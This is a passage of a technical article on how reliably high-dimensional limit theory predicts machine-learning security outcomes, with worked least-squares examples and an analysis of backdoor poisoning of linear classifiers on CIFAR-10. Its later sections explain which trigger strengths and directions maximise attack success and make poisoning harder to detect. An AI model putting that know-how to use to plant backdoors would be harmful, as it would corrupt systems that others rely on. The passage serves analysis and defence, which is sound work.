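# When high-dimensional limit theory can be trusted in machine-learning security analysis

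## What a high-dimensional prediction claims

High-dimensional limit theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that is used to calculate how well a model will perform without training it. It deals with models that use many features, such as the pixels of an image or the activations inside a neural network. Its formulas become exact as the number of training samples, n, and the number of features, p, grow to infinity together. Statisticians first used it to study ordinary prediction error. Researchers now also use it to study attacks, for example to predict how often a planted trigger will fool a classifier.

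An analyst assessing the security of a real system has one model, one dataset of fixed size, and an adversary to defend against. Whether a formula that is exact only in the infinite limit can guide the analyst depends on what the formula covers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, defines the three attacks that recur in this literature. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input to a finished model, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. In backdoor poisoning, the adversary plants a pattern (the trigger) in some training samples and later adds it to other inputs to make the model get them wrong. In membership inference, the adversary tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, which can reveal a diagnosis if the records came from a study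 of patients with a rare disease.

### From a training run to a formula

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The p weights chosen in training depend on the data sample, and nobody can predict them one by one. But the error rate depends on them only through a few aggregates, such as the length of the weight vector or how well it lines up with the true difference between the classes. When n and p are both large, these aggregates barely vary from one dataset to the next, and the theory gives equations for the values they approach. Statisticians call the resulting non-random formula a deterministic equivalent.

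Backdoor poisoning gives a compact example. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, model the data as two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with the same covariance. The attacker takes some training samples from the negative class, adds a trigger and flips their labels. At test time the attacker adds the trigger, at strength a, to a fresh negative sample. The share of such samples that the model then calls positive is

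attack success rate = Φ((a·h_v − h_μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The quantity h_v measures how far the trained weights point along the trigger, h_μ how far they point along the line between the class centres, and σ is the spread of the scores. All three come from a system of five equations in five unknowns. Its inputs are the poisoned share of the data, the trigger strength in training, the regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the class means and covariance, and the ratio of p to n. A computer solves it numerically.

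Other results have the same form. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) shows that the limiting error of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, depends only on the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, the signal strength and p/n. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers trained on inputs that an attacker has perturbed as harmfully as a given budget allows. For one family of attacks, the error under attack depends only on three numbers: the overlap between learned and true weights, the length of the learned weights, and a second measure of their size that matches the attacker's budget.

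### Two ways of going to infinity

The aspect ratio κ = p/n is the number of features per training sample. Some authors use n/p instead. In the proportional limit, n and p both go to infinity while κ tends to a fixed positive number. In the classical limit, which most textbook statistics uses, n goes to infinity while p stays fixed, so κ tends to zero.

The simplest case where the classical and proportional limits disagree is the estimation of a mean, which *Regularized Variational and Spectral Log-Density-Ratio Estimation in the Gaussian Location Model* (2026) includes as a preliminary step. A vector of p true means has squared length s, and its estimate is the average of n samples, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Each coordinate of the estimate has an error with variance 1/n, so the p errors together add p/n to the squared length on average. The squared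 length of the estimate therefore tends to s in the classical limit, where p/n tends to 0, and to s + κ in the proportional limit, where p/n tends to κ.

With s = 1, n = 500 and p = 250, the classical answer is 1 and the proportional answer is 1.5. The estimate varies around 1.5 from dataset to dataset, with variance (4s + 2κ)/n, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying both n and p by 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the centre at 1.5.

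Researchers use "finite-sample" for two different effects here. The excess of 0.5 arises because there are only two samples per feature, and the proportional limit accounts for all of it. The scatter of 0.1 arises because n is only 500, and the proportional limit leaves it out. When Flynn and colleagues describe a "finite-sample noise floor" in their backdoor model, they mean a term that grows with κ and vanishes when n is much larger than p, so their formula already includes it. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, use the same adjective for results that hold at any actual n and p. Finite-size error is a less ambiguous name for the difference between the limit at a given κ and the true value at the actual n and p. In the averaging example, this error is pure scatter, because the mean is exactly s + κ at every n. Most models also have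 a systematic offset, and researchers know how fast it shrinks for only some of them.

For logistic regression, the standard method for estimating class probabilities, the classical limit can be badly wrong. In classical theory, the estimates converge to the true coefficients with normally distributed errors. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (Sterzinger, 2026) describes what happens in the proportional limit. Above a critical κ, which depends on the signal strength and the intercept, the maximum-likelihood fit does not exist. Below it, the fit exists, but the coefficients are biased, typically away from zero, and more variable than classical theory predicts. The paper studies a penalised version that always has a finite solution when the features are not redundant, but even there the fitted intercept converges to a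 value other than the true intercept.

Work on language models often has few samples per feature. Researchers train probes, small classifiers that read a concept off a model's internal activations, and Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that these activations often have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples. They analyse such probes in the proportional limit with Gaussian data, and claim only that the analysis qualitatively matches the trends on real activations.

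### Where prediction and system can part

Five things can make a proportional-limit prediction disagree with the system in front of an assessor.

- Finite-size error: the actual n and p are finite, so the true value scatters around the limit and may sit to one side of it.
- The data may have the wrong distribution. Most of the theorems assume Gaussian features, and real data need not give the same answer as Gaussian data with matching means and covariances (when they do, the property is called Gaussian universality).
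- The model may belong to the wrong class, as when the theorem concerns a linear classifier and the deployed system is a deep network.
- The scaling may be wrong. Every limit holds some quantities fixed as n grows, and a poor choice of what to hold fixed turns the problem into a different one.
- The theorem may not cover the quantity of interest. An assessor often needs the probability of a rare event, or a worst case, where the theorem gives an average over typical draws.

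Only finite-size error goes away as n and p grow in proportion. The other four errors can be as large at a million samples as at five hundred.

The choice of scaling is easy to overlook because it looks like a technicality. The blog post *Nine and sixty ways* (2022) illustrates the choice with a clinical trial of 1,000 patients that has a 90% chance of detecting a given treatment effect. As the trial grows, a statistician can hold the effect fixed, which makes detection certain in the limit, or shrink the effect so that the chance of detection stays at 90%. Both are valid, but real trials are barely large enough to detect their effects, and only shrinking the effect keeps that true as the trial grows.

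Attack budgets raise the same issue. Vilucchio and colleagues assume that the budget scales with the dimension p so that, for an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, it stays bounded as p grows. A typical input in their model has length √p, so a budget of 1 is 1% of the input's length at 10,000 features and 0.1% at a million. A real attacker might instead be able to change 1% of the input's length at any resolution. In the limit of infinite p, that attack always succeeds against these classifiers, so the formula is no longer useful. An assessor can still put the actual budget into the formula at one fixed p, but can't use it to predict how vulnerability changes with resolution without first deciding how the budget changes.

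The aspect ratio p/n is less troublesome. A dataset has one n and one p, so no one can observe what p/n "tends to". *Which infinite sequence?* (2023), a post on the same blog about studies with two sample sizes, explains that any sequence of ratios within fixed bounds has a convergent subsequence. Assuming convergence is therefore usually harmless, and it is sensible to plug in the dataset's actual ratio. The post makes an exception for ratios that are informative in themselves, such as people per household, because a sample with a different ratio comes from a different population.

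Scaling can also remove the advantage of a more flexible model. Kernel regression predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, and it can fit curved relationships that a linear model cannot. Yet *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) shows that in one version of the proportional limit it does no better than a linear model. This is plausible because a general quadratic function of p features has about p²/2 coefficients, while the number of samples in the limit is only a fixed multiple of p. The paper presents the result as a caution about the limit, not as a general conclusion about kernels. An assessor who uses a formula for kernel regression from that limit may therefore be measuring the vulnerability of a linear model.

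### What convergence promises at one n

The backdoor theorem that Flynn and colleagues rely on gives convergence in probability, with no rate. For any tolerance, say 0.01, and any failure chance, say 5%, there is some N such that, for every n above N (with p growing in proportion), the quantity lies within 0.01 of its limit on at least 95% of datasets. The theorem guarantees that N exists but doesn't give its size, which might be 200 or 200 million. N depends on the distribution of the data, a complaint that the economics blog post *Asymptotically we Will all be Dead* makes about the ordinary sample average. Replacing the first million terms of the sequence with arbitrary numbers would not change the limit, so the theorem, taken strictly, rules out nothing at n = 500.

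The formula may still be a good guide at n = 500, but the grounds for trusting it there have to come from a proof with an explicit error bound or from simulation at the actual n and p. Sterzinger proves almost-sure convergence, a stronger mode that still gives no usable N by itself. He then runs simulations at varying n and plots the average fitted intercept, with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile, against the limit. A simulation like this tests only for finite-size error. It draws its data from the distribution that the theorem assumes, so its results would look just as good if real data followed a different one.

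### Why an adversary raises the stakes

Most of these theorems describe a typical training set, a typical test input and a trigger direction that has no special relation to the data. That is a reasonable description of what will happen in ordinary statistics, but an attacker has no reason to be typical and can choose at least the direction of the attack, the input and the timing.

Take the direction. Flynn and colleagues assume for their main results that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the classes. Their justification is that two random directions in high dimensions almost always are, and that standard trigger patches are not designed to match a class. That is fair for the usual patches. But an attacker who knows the class means can choose a trigger that overlaps with them, and then the assumption fails by design. (For the squared loss their appendix treats more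 general directions.)

Some theorems do include a worst case over perturbations of the input. The robust error that Vilucchio and colleagues compute, for example, allows the attacker the most damaging perturbation of each input within the budget, but then averages over inputs. If this error is 4%, one input in 25 fails under attack, and an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among inputs will search for one that fails.

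An attacker can choose when to attack. If a statement holds for 95% of training sets, it would fail two or three times a year for a system that retrains every week, and an attacker can wait for one of those failures. Attackers can also influence the training set itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service in which the attackers relied on the model updating itself after release. Once some of the training data come from an adversary, the probability that the statement fails for a random training set no longer bounds the risk.

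A correct prediction that one particular attack succeeds 3% of the time gives only a lower bound on the danger, since a different attack may do better. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and soon failed against better ones. A low predicted success rate is therefore informative to a defender only to the extent that the theorem covers the attacks an adversary would actually choose.

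## Least squares and ridge regression: a case where the error is known

A convergence theorem usually does not specify how large n must be for the limit to be accurate. For least squares with Gaussian features, we can calculate how far the limit is from the true average error at every n and p, because formulas exist for both. This setting has no attacker, but attack formulas use the same mathematics and have the same kinds of error.

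### The exact error and its limit

The training set has n samples, each with p < n Gaussian features. Each label is a fixed linear combination of the features, with coefficients β, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The least-squares coefficients b minimise the squared error on the training data. The excess prediction error is the average squared difference, on new inputs, between the predictions made with b and with β.

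Correlations between the features make no difference, because least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change of features. So let the features be independent with variance 1. The excess error is then the squared length of b − β. Given the matrix X of training features, b − β is Gaussian with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Gaussian features look the same from every direction, so the squared length splits into two independent factors (times σ²):

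- the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector in p dimensions, which has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom
- the value of (XᵀX)⁻¹ along any one fixed direction, say that of the first feature.

The reciprocal of the second factor has a simple meaning. The first feature's training values form a column of n numbers. Subtract everything that the other p − 1 columns can explain, and the squared length of the remainder is the reciprocal. The remainder lies in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions, so its squared length is chi-squared with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. For one training run, therefore,

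excess error / σ² = χ²(p) / χ²(n − p + 1)

where the two chi-squared variables are independent. The numerator has mean p. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is above 2, and an infinite mean otherwise. The average excess error is therefore p/(n − p − 1) in units of σ², and it is infinite at p = n − 1. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this formula to Breiman and Freedman and extend it to models with more features than samples.

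The limit follows from dividing the numerator and denominator by n. A chi-squared variable divided by its degrees of freedom tends to 1 as they grow, so the numerator tends to κ, the denominator to 1 − κ, and the error to κ/(1 − κ). Substituting the actual p/n for κ gives p/(n − p). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for a wider class of data, where features are linear mixtures of independent variables with finite fourth moments. The formula for finite n requires Gaussian features.

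The table below uses n = 200 and σ² = 1. Its last two columns describe single training runs and come from the chi-squared ratio above.

| Features p | Exact mean | Limit p/(n − p) | Median run | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 190 | 21.1 | 19 | 18.3 | 11.5 |
| 198 | 198 | 99 | 83 | infinite |
| 199 | infinite | 199 | 143 | undefined |

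Every row has the same sample size, but the limit is 1% too low in the first row and half the exact mean in the third. The ratio of the exact mean to the limit is 1 + 1/(n − p − 1), which depends only on the difference n − p. With 20,000 samples and 19,998 features, the limit is still half the exact mean.

A linear model can fit any set of training labels exactly once p reaches n, the interpolation threshold. Just below this threshold, some combination of the features hardly varies in the training data, so least squares estimates its coefficient almost entirely from noise.

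At a fixed κ, the difference n − p grows with n, so the relative error of the limit shrinks roughly as 1/(n(1 − κ)). Doubling n therefore roughly halves the error, which makes it possible to extrapolate from simulations at n and 2n. Getting the error down to 1% takes about 200 samples at κ = 0.5, 2,000 at κ = 0.95 and 10,000 at κ = 0.99.

In this example, defining κ as p/(n − 1) instead of p/n removes the error, because κ/(1 − κ) then equals the exact mean at every n. The two ratios have the same limit, so the convergence theorem can't be used to choose between them. For most models, nobody knows the corresponding correction.

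The same pattern appears above the threshold. Many coefficient vectors then fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. In the formula that Belkin and colleagues prove, the average excess error with p features is

‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n − 1)

and the limit that Hastie and colleagues derive differs only in having p − n in the last denominator. The first term is bias: n samples span only n of the p dimensions, and the fit misses the part of β that lies outside them. The second is variance from label noise. With n = 200 and p = 202, the exact variance is 200σ² and the limit gives 100σ². Gaussian features are not the only ones for which both kinds of formula exist. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives finite-sample and limiting risks for features taken from a discrete Fourier transform.

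### The average and the single run

At p = 199 the mean error is infinite, but each run's error is finite with probability 1, and half of all runs have an error below 143. The mean diverges because a few datasets have a nearly redundant combination of features, and their errors are large enough to dominate the average. In every row of the table, the limit lies between the median and the mean. Near the threshold, it describes a typical run fairly well but the average poorly.

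In security work, the median error helps an assessor with one trained model judge what that model is likely to do. Someone responsible for thousands of retrained models is concerned with their total error, which depends on the mean. Neither the median nor the mean gives the probability of a rare bad run, which requires a separate calculation.

Simulation can also mislead here, because the variance is finite only when n − p is above 3. At p = 198 the mean is 198 but the variance is infinite, so the average of a few hundred runs may fall well below 198 without any sign that something is wrong.

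Away from the threshold, variation between runs causes more prediction error than the limit's inaccuracy. At p = 100, the limit differs from the mean by 0.01, while individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.20. Correcting the limit would therefore barely improve a prediction for one model.

### All directions or one direction

How quickly the scatter shrinks depends on which quantity is being predicted. Given the training features, label noise produces variance in the fitted coefficient along each direction. An analyst can sum that variance over all p directions or take it along one direction fixed in advance. The table shows how much each of these two quantities varies from dataset to dataset, as a percentage of its mean, at κ = 0.5.

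| Quantity | n = 200 | n = 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise variance summed over all directions | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| Noise variance along one fixed direction | 14% | 1.4% |
| Excess error of one trained model | 20% | 2.0% |

With a hundred times more data, the scatter of the sum falls a hundredfold (a rate of 1/n), while that of the single direction falls only tenfold (1/√n). The sum's scatter shrinks faster because high values in some directions offset low values in others. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, describe this difference as familiar in random matrix theory and attribute the small scatter of such sums to correlations between eigenvalues.

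The fast rate holds only after averaging over the label noise. A model is trained on one set of noisy labels, and the last row shows that the random variation in its excess error shrinks at the slower rate, even though that error is a sum over all directions.

A backdoor trigger is a single direction, and its effect on a linear model's score is proportional to the component of the learned weights along that direction, which Flynn and colleagues call h_v. In least squares, the component of the fitted coefficients along a fixed unit vector has a standard deviation of σ/√(n − p − 1). That is 0.10σ at n = 200 and p = 100, and 0.01σ when both are a hundred times larger. A prediction about a trigger should therefore be noisier than one about overall accuracy, so good agreement on clean accuracy isn't evidence of equal agreement on the attack.

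Above the interpolation threshold, the bias also depends on the direction of β. With n = 200 and p = 400, the share of ‖β‖² that the fit misses averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.035. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) gives central limit theorems and confidence intervals for the prediction risk, and notes that the bias can change the rate of convergence. *On Eigenvector Statistics of Large-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Applications* (2026) applies its fluctuation theorem only to the variance, explaining that fluctuations in the bias may depend on how β lines up with the eigenvectors of the feature covariance.

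### How a ridge penalty removes the blow-up

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ‖b‖² to the squared training error. (Hastie and colleagues divide the squared error by n first, so their λ is smaller by a factor of n.) Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s, the training features have total squared length s, and least squares estimates the coefficient with variance σ²/s, which grows without bound as s approaches zero. Ridge multiplies this estimate by s/(s + λ), which reduces the variance to σ²s/(s + λ)². This is at most σ²/(4λ) for every s, so a nearly redundant combination of features can no longer produce an enormous error.

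The penalty also adds bias, because it shrinks the true signal along with the noise. Take n = 200, p = 199 and independent features, with ‖β‖² = σ² = 1. Without a penalty, the median error is 143 and the mean is infinite. With λ = 20, the large-n formulas in the next subsection give a variance of 1.14 and a bias of 0.15. The total of 1.29 is still worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. With λ = 200, the variance is 0.17 and the bias is 0.45, and the total of 0.62 is better than predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues show that for independent features, a well-chosen penalty gives a lower limiting error than no penalty at every κ and every signal strength, and that in the limit cross-validation finds a penalty that is just as good.

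An assessor who works with a penalised model therefore has less reason to worry about p being close to n, provided the penalty λ is not too small. As λ goes to zero, the problem at the threshold returns.

### Error bounds at a finite sample size

Misiakiewicz and Saeed study kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a possibly infinite list of features computed from the input. They give deterministic equivalents that use the actual n and the actual feature covariance, along with a theorem that bounds the error at that n. Let s₁, s₂, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance, and let c_j² be the part of the label's variance that comes from the j-th eigenvector. The first step is to solve

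n − λ/λ* = Σ_j s_j/(s_j + λ*)

for the effective regularisation λ*. This is the penalty that would shrink the signal by the same amount if there were infinitely many samples. The second step is to compute D = Σ_j s_j²/(s_j + λ*)², roughly the number of directions that the model makes use of. Then

variance = σ² D/(n − D)

bias = [λ*² Σ_j c_j²/(s_j + λ*)²] / (1 − D/n)

and the predicted test error is the sum of the two plus σ², the noise in the test label itself.

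We can check the variance formula against the exact result for least squares. When p is below n, D tends to p as λ goes to zero, so the formula becomes σ²p/(n − p). This is the same as the proportional limit, which has a known error of one part in n − p − 1. A deterministic equivalent is therefore still an approximation, even when it uses the actual n and covariance.

The simplest version of the theorem covers features whose quadratic forms stay close to their means. Independent coordinates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, known as sub-Gaussian, qualify after a linear change of features. The label noise must be sub-Gaussian too. Then, with probability at least 1 − n^(−D′) for any chosen D′,

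|true test error − prediction| ≤ C · ν⁶ · (log n)^3.5/√n · prediction

The bound is relative, so the permitted deviation shrinks with the predicted error. It holds for any target function with finite variance, whereas an earlier theorem by Cheng and Montanari applied only to very smooth targets.

The bound depends on the penalty λ through the factor ν, which equals 1 plus a term proportional to 1/λ. When λ is small, halving λ can multiply the bound by up to 64. The theorem requires λ to be positive and ν⁸(log n)^3.5 to be at most K√n. The user can choose K, but a larger K changes the constant C. A more general version allows λ = 0 when there are many weak features whose combined effect acts like a penalty. Ordinary least squares with p below n has no such features, so neither version covers the one case in which the error is known exactly.

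These bounds are too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. The theorem does not specify C, but even if C and ν were both 1, the permitted relative error would be about 24, or 2,400%, at n = 200 and 9.8 at a million samples. It would fall below 100% only at around two billion samples. In practice, ν is not close to 1. It is about 3.3 in the ridge example above with λ = 200, which multiplies the bound by a further 1,300. Misiakiewicz and Saeed say that they did not optimise the dependence on λ and do not expect the sixth power to be the best possible.

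A bound can still be very loose when all its constants are written out. Belkin and colleagues give such a concentration bound for least squares. At κ = 0.5, it guarantees with 95% probability that the variance is within about 20% of its predicted value, but only once p reaches about 40 million. The chi-squared ratio shows that 400 features and 800 samples are enough for the same accuracy.

The formulas are far more accurate in simulations than the bounds guarantee. Misiakiewicz and Saeed test them on synthetic data and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, averaging 50 runs at each of many sample sizes up to 20,000, and find excellent agreement even at small n. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, also find close agreement for random-feature regression at n = 100, with simulated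 points centred on the predicted curves. For the MNIST comparison, the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients were estimated from 25,000 images, more than any of the training sets contained, and an assessor may not have that much data. The comparison also goes beyond the theorem, whose assumptions are hard to verify on real images.

The theorem's conditions indicate that the error may be large when the penalty is small, and its rate implies that the error should fall roughly as 1/√n. The actual size of the error has to be estimated by simulation.

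### Where a min-max proof takes the limit

Least squares and ridge have explicit formulas for the fitted coefficients. Logistic regression and adversarial training don't, and many proofs about such methods rely on the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which grew out of comparison inequalities that Gordon published in 1985. It applies when training amounts to a problem of the form

Φ = min over w, max over u, of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u)

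where G is an n-by-p matrix of independent standard Gaussians and ψ collects the terms that don't involve G. The theorem compares Φ with an easier problem, in which two independent Gaussian vectors, g of length n and h of length p, replace the matrix:

φ = min over w, max over u, of ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw + ψ(w, u)

If w and u range over closed, bounded sets and ψ is continuous, then for every number t

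P(Φ ≤ t) ≤ 2 P(φ ≤ t)

If the sets are also convex and ψ is convex in w and concave in u, the same bound holds with the signs inside both probabilities reversed, P(Φ ≥ t) ≤ 2 P(φ ≥ t). Both bounds hold at every n and p, so an event of this type that has a 1% chance in the easy problem has at most a 2% chance in the real one.

Least squares with σ² = 1 shows where the limit comes in. Let w = b − β and let ε be the vector of label noise. The length of the residual, ‖ε − Xw‖, is the maximum of uᵀ(ε − Xw) over vectors u of length at most 1, so the problem has the required form. In the easy problem, the best u points along ε + ‖w‖g and the best w points directly away from h. Only the length of w, call it α, remains to be chosen, and φ is the minimum over α of

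‖ε + αg‖ − α‖h‖

or zero if this expression goes negative. Everything up to here is exact. The limit enters when the proof replaces ‖ε + αg‖ by √(n(1 + α²)) and ‖h‖ by √p, the values that these lengths approach as n and p grow. Minimising √(1 + α²) − α√κ then gives α² = κ/(1 − κ), the same limit as before.

To transfer this answer to the trained model, the proof applies the inequality again with w restricted to vectors whose length differs from α by more than some tolerance. If the restricted minimum is almost always higher than the unrestricted one, the length of the true solution is almost always within that tolerance of α. For an attack, the proof would instead restrict the component of w along the trigger or the error under attack.

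Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, follow this route for regression with other penalties. They compare the training problem with one that involves independent Gaussian vectors, replace that problem with its infinite-population version, and describe the solution with two equations in two unknowns. The second step introduces the finite-size error.

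Replacing random lengths with fixed ones is least safe near the interpolation threshold. At n = 200 and p = 190, ‖h‖ exceeds ‖g‖ in about 36% of draws. In those draws φ is zero, which corresponds to a perfect fit to the training data, but least squares with fewer features than samples cannot fit noisy labels perfectly. At n = 20,000 and p = 19,000, where κ is the same, ‖h‖ exceeds ‖g‖ in about two draws in 10,000.

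## Backdoor triggers in linear classifiers, tested on CIFAR-10

Flynn and colleagues apply the proportional limit to a backdoor attack on a linear classifier and compare the predictions with the behavior of classifiers trained on real images. Their main, counter-intuitive result is that a stronger trigger in the training data can make the attack weaker.

### The attack

The data model has two equally common Gaussian classes, labelled +1 and −1, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance C. The attacker poisons a share q of the training set by adding αv to negative samples and relabelling them as positive. The trigger direction v has length 1, so α is the strength of the training trigger. The strength of the test trigger is still a.

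The attacker has more freedom over α than over a. Physical constraints, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign, limit the test trigger but don't apply to a trigger in a training file. Flynn and colleagues therefore fix a and vary α.

The defender trains a linear classifier with a ridge penalty λ and a convex loss, such as the logistic or squared loss. A sample's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct classification. Multiplying each sample's features by its label turns the clean samples of both classes into a single Gaussian cloud centred at μ. The poisoned samples form a second, smaller cloud centred at αv − μ. Training adjusts the weights to give both clouds positive margins.

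### Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian proxy

In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021), Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues derived exact limits for any number of Gaussian clouds and any convex loss. Flynn and colleagues use this result to replace the trained weights with a Gaussian random vector. Its mean and covariance come from the five equations behind their own formula for attack success.

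The equations are easiest to understand through a model trained on all the samples except one. Because the held-out sample played no part in training, its margin is Gaussian, with a mean that depends on its cloud. Adding the sample to the training set shifts the weights in the direction that increases its margin, and the slope of the loss at the new margin determines the size of the shift. Under the logistic loss, the shift is largest for badly misclassified samples and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

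The equations then form a loop:

1. The distribution of margins determines the average pull of each cloud and the mean squared pull.
2. The pulls determine the weights. Their mean is a combination of the two cloud centres, each multiplied by its cloud's total pull. Along an eigenvector of C with variance s², the result is then scaled by 1/(λ + τs²), where τ is the average curvature of the loss. The noise in individual samples adds a random part, whose covariance is proportional to the mean squared pull divided by n.
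3. The weights determine the distribution of margins.

A solution is a set of values that stays the same after a pass through the loop. A computer finds one in a few seconds.

### Three predictions

The first prediction is that clean accuracy rises with α. At α = 0, the poisoned samples are mislabelled negatives, and they pull the weights away from μ. As α grows, the classifier can use the trigger direction to fit them, so they interfere less with the clean classes. The alignment h_μ between the weights and μ therefore increases.

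The second is that attack success peaks at a finite α. A weak training trigger barely distinguishes the poisoned samples, so the classifier puts little weight on it. A very strong one needs only a tiny weight to classify the poisoned samples correctly, after which they stop pulling. For the squared loss, the alignment with the trigger has the form

h_v = Aα / (B + Dα²)

with constants A, B and D that do not depend on α. When q is small and v is an eigenvector with variance s², the peak is near √((s² + λ/τ)/q). With a small penalty, that is about 4.5 standard deviations of the data along v if 5% of the samples are poisoned. Under the logistic loss, h_v falls at least as fast as (log α)/α once α is large.

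The peak depends on keeping the test trigger fixed. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse similar Gaussian data but give the test trigger the same strength as the training trigger. In their linear model, attack success rises towards a limit below 100% without falling. A stronger training trigger can therefore lower attack success only when the attacker cannot strengthen the test trigger to match.

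The third prediction is that the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least. Clean samples hardly differ along that direction, so they do little to counteract the poisoned samples' effect on the weights. In the formula, a smaller s² makes 1/(λ + τs²) larger. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, since the strength that an attacker needs along an eigenvector is proportional to s, although they write that high-variance directions require less strength. An earlier analysis, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), concludes that if the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily small trigger along it can succeed.

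Flynn and colleagues prove more for the squared loss than for the logistic loss, which they test on images. For the squared loss, they prove in the proportional limit that h_μ rises, that h_v has a single peak and that the lowest-variance direction maximises h_v. For the logistic loss, they prove in that limit only that h_v has a peak. Their proof that h_μ ends higher than it started applies only in the classical limit, when μ is an eigenvector of C, and their evidence for the best direction under this loss is numerical.

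### Why the classical limit misses the rise in clean accuracy

A higher h_μ does not guarantee higher accuracy. A clean positive sample has a Gaussian score with mean h_μ and variance σ², so

clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ/σ)

and, if μ and v are orthogonal eigenvectors of C with variances s_μ² and s_v²,

σ² = c·h_μ² + s_v²·h_v² + ζ, where c = s_μ²/‖μ‖².

The first two terms come from the mean of the proxy weights. The third, ζ, comes from their random part and is the noise floor. Each of the p directions contributes an error of order 1/n, so ζ is roughly proportional to κ and vanishes in the classical limit.

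Suppose that the trigger term s_v²·h_v² is small enough to ignore. Then

clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ / √(c·h_μ² + ζ))

If ζ is zero, the mean score and its scatter are both proportional to h_μ, so h_μ cancels and the accuracy is Φ(1/√c) whatever the signal. If ζ is positive, part of the scatter does not depend on h_μ, so accuracy rises as h_μ grows.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Take C as the identity, μ of length 1, v orthogonal to μ, 5% of samples poisoned, the squared loss, a negligible penalty and a test trigger of strength 3. The formulas that Flynn and colleagues derive then reduce to

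h_μ = (0.9 + 0.0475α²)/(2 + 0.0975α²)

h_v = 0.145α/(2 + 0.0975α²)

ζ = κ/(1 − κ) · (1 − 0.9h_μ − 0.05αh_v)

The factor κ/(1 − κ) is the limiting error of least squares, and the bracketed term after it acts as the label noise.

| Training trigger α | Clean accuracy, κ = 0.32 | Clean accuracy, classical limit | Attack success, κ = 0.32 | Attack success, classical limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
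| 0 | 74.1% | 84.1% | 26% | 16% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 83.3% | 45% | 42% |
| 4.5 | 74.6% | 82.7% | 51% | 52% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 83.4% | 44% | 41% |
| very large | 76.2% | 84.1% | 24% | 16% |

At κ = 0.32, clean accuracy rises by two percentage points. In the classical limit, it starts and ends at the same value and dips in between, because the trigger term that the derivation left out adds scatter when h_v is large. Clean accuracy therefore rises only if the noise floor matters more than the trigger term. Even at κ = 0.32, it dips slightly near α = 1, by less than 0.01 points, although h_μ rises throughout. Attack success peaks in both limits, so an analyst could have used either one to find out whether there is a peak.

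The noise floor also affects how easily a defender can detect the attack. Seddik and Seddik work in the classical limit and find that poisoning leaves clean accuracy unchanged to first order in the poisoned share. With a noise floor, clean accuracy drops roughly in proportion to that share. In the example, the unpoisoned classifier is 76.4% accurate. Poisoning 5% of the samples at α = 0 lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, and poisoning 0.5% lowers it by about 0.2. Very strong triggers eliminate nearly all of this drop. They would therefore be harder to notice for a defender who watches clean accuracy for signs of tampering, although Flynn and colleagues describe strong training triggers as helping the defender.

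### The comparison with real images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Flynn and colleagues take the 12,000 images of airplanes and automobiles and use about 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so p = 3,072 and κ is about 0.32. Airplanes are the negative class, and the attacker wants the classifier to label them as automobiles.

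The trigger brightens a 2×2 patch in the top-left corner by raising all 12 color values (three per pixel) equally. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), a test trigger of strength 0.5 raises each value by 0.14. The training trigger ranges over 20 strengths from 0 to 1.5, and the strongest raises each value by 0.43. The attacker poisons 5% of the data, and the defender uses logistic regression with λ = 0.0001.

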